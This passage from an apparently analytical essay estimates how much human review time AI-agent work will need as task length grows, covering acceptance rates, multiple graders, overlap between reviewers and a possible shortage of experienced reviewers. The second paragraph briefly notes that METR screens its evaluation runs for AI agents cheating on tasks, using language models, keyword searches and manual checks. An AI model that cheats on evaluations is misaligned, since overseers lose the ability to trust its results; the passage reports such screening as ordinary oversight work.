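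More reliable agents would reduce the time spent on rejected work, but only up to a point. Raising the acceptance rate from 35% to 100% would cut review hours per accepted deliverable by a factor of 2.9, which about six months of growth in task length would offset at b = 1. Reviewers would save more time if they trusted such an agent enough to check only some of its work.

METR already reviews its own test results selectively. Each evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, and METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag those that may involve cheating. Several people then examine the flagged runs. Reviewing a tenth of all deliverables would cut total review time by 90%, but each deliverable reviewed would be just as hard to judge. It would also leave errors in the rest, which may be acceptable for internal tools but not for payment systems.

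### Why the scenarios may be too low

The table assumes one reviewer per deliverable. If one grader's reliability is 0.4, a combined reliability of 0.8 requires six graders. At b = 1, they would spend a total of 26 hours on a 16-hour task, which is longer than doing the task. If graders agree less about longer work, the number needed will keep rising with task length, so total review time will grow with a higher exponent. Starting from a single reviewer's 4.3 hours on a 16-hour task, an exponent of 1.25 would give about 780 hours of total review on a 1,024-hour task, compared with 276 hours at an exponent of 1.

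Extra reviewers may be worth having even if they agree on the verdict, because they tend to notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that only 3.4% of the points raised by two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped. Many of the other points may have been minor, but with so little overlap, one careful reader is unlikely to have found everything worth fixing.

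The hours could also be higher if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in longer work. Keeping that share constant would take extra time, which the b = 1 row doesn't include and nobody has measured.

GDPval's requests also included the background graders needed. Reviewers of a six-month project would have to learn what changed along the way and why. If they already knew because they had followed the project closely, the hours they spent following it should count towards the total.

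The scenarios also assume that enough people will be able to review the work. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026. Diario TI points out that the study doesn't prove AI caused this, and Anthropic was still hiring more technical staff overall. But if other companies do the same, they could cause the shortage of experienced reviewers that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts. The shortage would be most noticeable in several years, when tasks may be much longer.
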